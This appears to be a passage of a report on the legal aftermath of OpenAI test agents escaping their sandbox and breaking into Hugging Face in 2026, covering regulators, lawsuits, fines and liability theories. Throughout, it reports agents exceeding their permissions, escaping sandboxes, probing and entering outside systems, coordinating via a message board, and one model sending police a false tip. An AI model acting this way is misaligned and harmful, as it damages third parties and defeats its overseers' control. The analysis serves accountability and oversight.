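The Commission's legal powers did not give it complete information about incidents. Virkkunen said in November that it had received incident reports but had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She also said that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. Demanding that a company list every breach of containment is a sensible way to find incidents unknown to officials, but the company can list only those it has found. Anthropic's first search missed a January intrusion, so even an honest list in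 July would have omitted it.

Powers to inspect and test have a similar limit. An evaluator can learn that a model tends to exceed its instructions, but would need the company's logs to find out whether the model had already broken into someone's computers. Regulators would also need enough staff to read them. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

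Victims can also warn officials, as Hugging Face did when it reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Australia could not rely on a victim's report because the victim was the government, which had not noticed the incident. Britain learned of AISI's July incident without a developer's consent only because its own institute was running the test.

Employees may know of an incident before any victim does. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents had taken control of the package service. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations of the Act to the AI Office. An employee who wanted to report an internal test would first have to guess whether the Act applied to it.

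## August to December 2026: lawsuits and the question of liability

A person who broke into Hugging Face's servers the way OpenAI's agents did could go to prison. But American hacking laws generally apply to people who meant to enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote two days after OpenAI's announcement, describes the incident as "harm without malicious intent".

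Many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. If a human employee had written that before breaking in, prosecutors would have had good evidence of intent. But they cannot charge a program, and it is legally unsettled whether an agent's written reasoning can be treated as the intent of the company that runs it. Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the problem of intent at the Senate hearing on 30 September. Ohm thought that several older laws might still apply, and attorneys general and advocacy groups spent the autumn trying to use them.

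### Laws that do not require intent to harm

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and fell short of it, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The defendant need not have intended the harm. OpenAI left the tests unmonitored and restarted them after one escape, which is plenty of evidence that it was careless. But the plaintiff must also have suffered a loss, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

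Hugging Face had the most obvious claim but did not pursue it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing. As of late July, when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had agreed to neither request. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which had by then indicated that it would not sue.

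Product liability is stricter. The plaintiff must prove that a defect in the product caused an injury, but usually doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including two for product liability, two for negligence and one for public nuisance. In a private lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to start selling the model sooner.

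The Hugging Face attack fits this theory badly. OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but it ran Sol in the test without the filters it applies to customers' requests, so the test did not show a defect in the product customers received.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A plaintiff can sue under it by showing that a business broke another law or was likely to deceive the public. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue without showing that anyone lost money. The law provides for court orders and the return of money, not damages.

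A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. Whoever brings the case must show that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The agents are known to have entered only a few organisations' systems in July, so a state has to argue that the danger to everyone who relies on the internet is itself the nuisance.

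Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, partly because reasonable care cannot make them safe. Evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with ordinary precautions helps a plaintiff prove negligence, but it weakens the argument for strict liability by suggesting that reasonable care can make testing safe.

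### The attorneys general's letter

Fifteen Republican attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and warned that courts could punish it for losing evidence. The categories covered the attack, earlier intrusions by any OpenAI model, notes that agents had left for one another, and complaints about safeguards.

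This was a sensible first demand because the developer holds nearly all the evidence in such a case. But OpenAI had already erased the agents' first message board.

The attorneys general also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. But a long halt would force OpenAI to either hold back new models or release them knowing less about them.

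The letter mentioned possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws without specifying any. On 21 August Alabama began an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and sent OpenAI a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the incident a "massive" data breach. That description is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the test. Alabama may have a better case if it can show that OpenAI misled people in the state about its safety practices.

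### Suing on behalf of other people

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed what appears to be the first lawsuit over the attack. It accused OpenAI of violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The act prohibits intentionally getting into computers and taking information without authorisation, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), a reposted Politico story. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, decided that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not.

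One difficulty for LASST is establishing intent. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This does not settle whether OpenAI intended the access, though it is a natural view of who should pay, since employers usually have to pay for harm their staff do at work. A court could find intent in the agents' reasoning, or in the company's decision to keep running agents it knew were misbehaving, but either finding would extend the law.

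The other difficulty is that, as far as LASST knows, no AI agent has hacked it. It is therefore suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show a loss of its own. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time countering one of Aetna's policies. OpenAI could reply that explaining the dangers of AI is LASST's normal work.

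LASST has asked for a court order that would bar OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission and make the company change how it develops AI. LASST is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

Whitmer is also a lawyer in a broader case that four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents outside cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents tried to get into a digital library at the University of New Mexico. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

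The groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and "must be stopped". Their case depends much more than LASST's on the claim that AI could escape human control altogether, which they support largely with the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk. Those statements are fair evidence that executives take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that a particular business practice is unlawful.

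### California's investigation and complaint

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and reported it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing to work with the state.

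California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It does not allege that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. At a press conference reported by Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

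The unfair competition claim is partly about what OpenAI told users and the public. The state says the company repeatedly assured them that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. It alleges that OpenAI was in fact breaking its own internal policies and pressing on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

This may be the easiest part of the case to prove, because it does not depend on what the agents intended. OpenAI has conceded that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the July tests. Much will depend on the exact wording of its assurances, since a promise about ChatGPT may not cover research models.

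In its nuisance claim, California argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes other incidents in the complaint, including some involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

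The state also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. An agent running an internal research model got out of its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours, long enough for an agent to do a lot, before human reviewers intervened. The response was still faster than in July, when staff took five and a half hours after an alert to start stopping the runs.

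### What the figure of 80 counts

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the day of the lawsuit it had published accounts of 27 such incidents, at most about a third of the total. OpenAI had not given Representative Casar a similar count when he asked in August.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The 80 are cases that OpenAI reported as losses of control, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The cases OpenAI has published range from an agent that put a practice spreadsheet on a public website to the break-in at Hugging Face, which Altman has called the most severe incident the company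 has found.

By late September, OpenAI's models had broken into outside organisations or tried to in about a dozen incidents, according to a New York Times report summarised by Enikos, a Greek news site. The two totals come from different dates and may use different definitions, so subtracting one from the other would be unreliable.

The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, Bonta received a total number of incidents but not the information needed to judge how bad they were.

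OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has added, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outsiders' systems. But it is a weak legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI's test was also the only one in which agents broke through a working barrier to reach outsiders and hundreds of them coordinated an attack. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

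No court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law in any of these cases by early December.

### A $400,000 fine, or far more

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2).

The number of violations is uncertain, however. Some of the 80 incidents may have broken no law, especially if the agents affected only OpenAI's own computers, while a single incident can include many unauthorised entries. Misleading statements would be separate violations, which a court might count by statement or by recipient. California has also sued 100 unnamed "Does", which lets it add defendants later.

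| If one violation is | Number of violations | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| One loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| One agent's part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| One recorded action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| One customer misled about safety (hypothetical number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The third row is unlikely, since most of the recorded actions were not separate break-ins. The fourth has a partial precedent, although it looks far-fetched. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the courts imposed a $1,250 penalty for each deceptive communication. Judges have wide discretion over these penalties and can set them below the maximum.

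The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those would be hard to calculate for a research model that had no customers.

A court order could matter more than all but the largest of these sums. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the lawsuit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. It has already adopted rules of this kind, but it can change them at any time. If it disobeyed a court order, a judge could hold it in contempt. An order could also cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, for which SB 53 requires little.

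Such an order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have trouble writing one that stays useful as the technology changes. A company could comply with an order to monitor every test and still ignore the alerts, as OpenAI did in June, so the order would also need to set a deadline for acting on them.

Even if California loses the lawsuit, it may learn about the incidents that OpenAI has not described, because both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before a trial.

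### Was the attack foreseeable?

OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", and California calls it predictable. Both can be right, because negligence law usually requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the way it came about. Few people expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves through a message board, but a model that is good at hacking, is running without its usual filters and has a route to the internet might well break into someone else's systems.

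The most damaging evidence about what executives knew appeared in The New York Times on 29 September. It reported that, months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no security protocols. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the article's opening paragraphs.

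The newspaper had seen messages, so the evidence for the warnings goes beyond anonymous recollection, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the workers' word. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the warning was about other tests, because the executives' reply concerned models with a release schedule and most of the agents in the July attack ran a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the employees were worried about monitoring, and poor monitoring let the July attack go unnoticed.

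Enikos adds that employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. A court deciding what OpenAI knew would want to know whether the emails reached Brockman and Stuckey.

Marcus expects the story to be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit and predicts high punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. He compares it to the Ford Pinto, which Ford sold in the 1970s despite knowing that the fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. The emails would help a plaintiff, but neither LASST nor California has asked for any damages, so his prediction depends on a victim deciding to sue.

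There were also signs in the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as 13 May. The agents used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. He and others who reviewed the evidence found no sign that this led to a breach. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, though researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described.

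This discovery is better evidence of what OpenAI could have found than of what it knew, because Wiedermann-Moeller uncovered the probing only months later. The alert of 27 June is much stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew, since staff traced it to the right test and let the test continue. If a court accepts OpenAI's account of that alert, the company will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable when it restarted the tests on 7 July.

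The next defendant will find it even harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack. Whatever the courts decide about July's events, every developer now knows that agents can break out of a test and attack a third party. A warning shot therefore has a legal effect even if no legislature responds to it, because by December a court may expect, at a minimum, precautions that seemed excessive in June.

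### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Senator Josh Hawley wants a simpler rule, "if you break it, you pay for it," which he presented to the Senate hearing as a standard doctrine of American law. Taken literally, it is stricter than current law, because American courts usually make people pay for accidents only if they were careless. Ohm's proposal was narrower. He asked Congress to consider such a rule for agents that injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. That would probably have excluded the attack on Hugging Face, which Hawley's rule would have covered.

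The practical case for strict liability is that outsiders struggle to prove carelessness. Even METR and Redwood, whom OpenAI had invited in, had to leave its safeguards out of their inquiry. If an agent entered a small company's database, the company would have to get evidence of carelessness from a reluctant defendant. Under strict liability, it would need to prove only that the agent did the damage. Ohm also expects "a lot of confusing case law" if courts have to stretch the existing rules.

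The liability rule also affects which tests are worth running. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage to outsiders. Better isolation would cost $1 million and cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected damage from $5 million to $500,000. A developer that could be liable for negligence has good reason to buy the isolation. If it does, it has taken reasonable care, so outsiders bear the remaining $500,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability the developer bears that too, so it has a reason to consider whether to run the test at all.

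Critics of liability worry that it will discourage developers from testing dangerous abilities, which society wants them to do. The worry is justified if the rule covers tests but not released models, since a company could then save money by testing less. If the rule covers both, a company that skips a test would still be liable for harm the model causes after release, and would probably owe more. Liability is harder to assign when outsiders run the tests. Irregular's misconfiguration let out models that Anthropic, Google and Meta had built, and the "you break it" rule does not settle whether the developer or the tester should pay. A nonprofit such as METR might be unable to afford insurance against a model's escape.

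Liability may also discourage disclosure. If outsiders would discover only one intrusion in four without the developer's help, a company that stays silent avoids three quarters of its expected liability. Real victims may detect an even smaller share, since Hugging Face is the only organisation known to have detected one of these intrusions itself. Bonta has made the 80 incidents that OpenAI counted and reported a central part of his case, so another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

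The evidence from this autumn is mixed. OpenAI went from publishing six cases in September to 27 by mid-November while several states were investigating it, so legal risk did not stop it from disclosing cases. But if California's account is right, OpenAI told investigators little about the other 50 or more. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report intrusions, punishing concealment heavily and lowering the penalties for those that report promptly, as Australia plans to do.

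Others object that the harm was too small to justify new rules. The small size of the harm hardly matters for compensation, since a company that does little damage owes little. It matters more for deterrence, because a developer that pays only for the limited harm of a warning shot has little financial reason to prevent a larger disaster.

Some disasters would also cost more than a company could pay. According to the advocacy groups' complaint of 12 November, Anthropic told investors that month that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts act before such a catastrophe, by adding punitive damages in cases where conduct caused limited harm but risked much greater harm. To apply his proposal to the Hugging Face incident, a jury would have to estimate how likely a much worse attack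 was, and AI researchers who have studied the July transcripts disagree about that.
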